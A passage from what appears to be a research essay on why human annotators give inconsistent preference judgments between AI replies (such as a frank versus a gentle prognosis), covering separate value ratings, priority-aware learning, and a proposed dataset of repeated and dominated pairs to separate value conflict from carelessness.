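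A person may keep both options because their values conflict, but Benavoli and colleagues also describe a person with a single utility who keeps both because the options are too close to tell apart. The two cases look the same until a researcher improves one of the options and asks again.

Once the assistant has learned that the frank reply is best on one utility and the gentle reply on the other, it has no basis for ranking one above the other. Deferring is then safe by the person's own standards, because neither choice is worse on both utilities. But deferring takes the person's time, and in the single-utility version of the game, even a small penalty for communicating stops a fully certain assistant from deferring. Deferring may also return the conflict to someone who can't resolve it. In the prognosis case, though, the assistant would be asking the patient, who is not the annotator and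 may not be torn. Many patients could readily say how much they want to know.

### Asking about the values directly

Developers could also replace "which reply is better?" with separate questions about honesty and kindness. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rating specific dimensions separately when a reply has both strengths and weaknesses. If the prognosis annotator always calls the frank reply more honest and the gentle one kinder, but varies in which they call better overall, they are inconsistent in how they weigh honesty against kindness. If their answers about honesty vary too, carelessness or an unclear question becomes more likely.

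Asking about each value separately does not show how to combine the values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers who need an overall judgment give explicit guidance, such as putting accuracy ahead of fluency. Telling the annotator to put honesty ahead of kindness would probably make their answers much more consistent. But the labels would then reflect the developer's trade-off, and the consistency would not be evidence that the annotator agrees with it.

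Flanigan and Si outline priority-aware learning, a way to learn the person's own trade-off. The person first describes in words how the assistant should and should not behave, then compares pairs of replies and explains each answer. When an explanation reveals a new priority, the learner adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers. The learner needs the comparisons only to estimate the weights on the priorities. This approach can include priorities such as treating young and old patients alike, which a learner might never discover from the comparisons alone.

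The hard step is turning a sentence such as "don't frighten people unnecessarily" into a utility function. Flanigan and Si concede this, but argue that exact numbers are not the goal and that people probably don't have them in mind anyway. They have not tested the procedure on people. It depends on whether people can state their real reasons, and someone who chose the gentle reply because it was shorter may sincerely say they chose it because it was kinder.

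The conflict reading gives the clearest reason to ask these questions, but they could also be useful under the error reading. In Shubatt and Yang's account, people have a true ranking but struggle to apply it when there are trade-offs. Separate questions would spare people from making those trade-offs, which is the hardest part, but the learner would still need to find out how they weigh the considerations against each other.

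### A small dataset that could separate the causes

Suppose ten annotators each give 400 answers over several weeks. Each judges 340 ordinary pairs and judges 20 of them two more times, which adds 40 answers. Half of the repeated pairs involve an obvious trade-off between values. The last 20 answers concern dominated pairs, in which one reply is at least as good as the other in every respect, such as the frank reply and its clumsy copy. The repeats and dominated pairs make up 15% of the work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and preferably repeating them in a new session.

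The repeated questions show how often people change their answers and whether they do so more on trade-offs, but not why. A person torn between values may reverse as often as one who finds a sum difficult, and three answers are too few to distinguish a lasting change of mind from ordinary wavering.

Dominated pairs measure carelessness. If annotators pick the worse reply 5% of the time, and make mistakes equally often on other pairs, someone with a stable preference would answer the same pair differently the second time in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. Carelessness alone would then not explain a reversal rate of 40% on the trade-offs. Difficulty still might, because dominated pairs leave nothing to weigh up and so don't test for it. Twenty pairs are also too few to measure one person's carelessness well, since a single error is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Pooling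 the answers from all the annotators would narrow the range to between 2% and 9%, if there were ten errors in 200 answers and the errors were independent.

The form could split the undecided option into "about equally good" and "torn", then ask annotators who choose either one which reply they would pick if they had to. Neither button would save effort, so annotators should be less likely to overuse them, and the forced answers could still be used for ordinary training. If someone often pressed the buttons on dominated pairs, that would suggest they were doing so without thinking. The extra question might also discourage people who really are torn from saying so. Reports of being torn would show which pairs annotators experience as conflicts, but not whether an hour's thought would have resolved them.

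Annotators could also give a brief reason each time they judge a repeated pair. If the reason changes with the answer, for example from "more honest" to "less frightening", that is what we would expect from a value conflict. If the answer reverses but the reason stays the same, a slip or a difficult judgment is more likely. However, people can invent a reason after choosing, and writing it down may make them stick to it next time. To detect the second problem, researchers could ask for reasons on only a random half of the repeated pairs and check whether annotators reverse their answers less often on that half.
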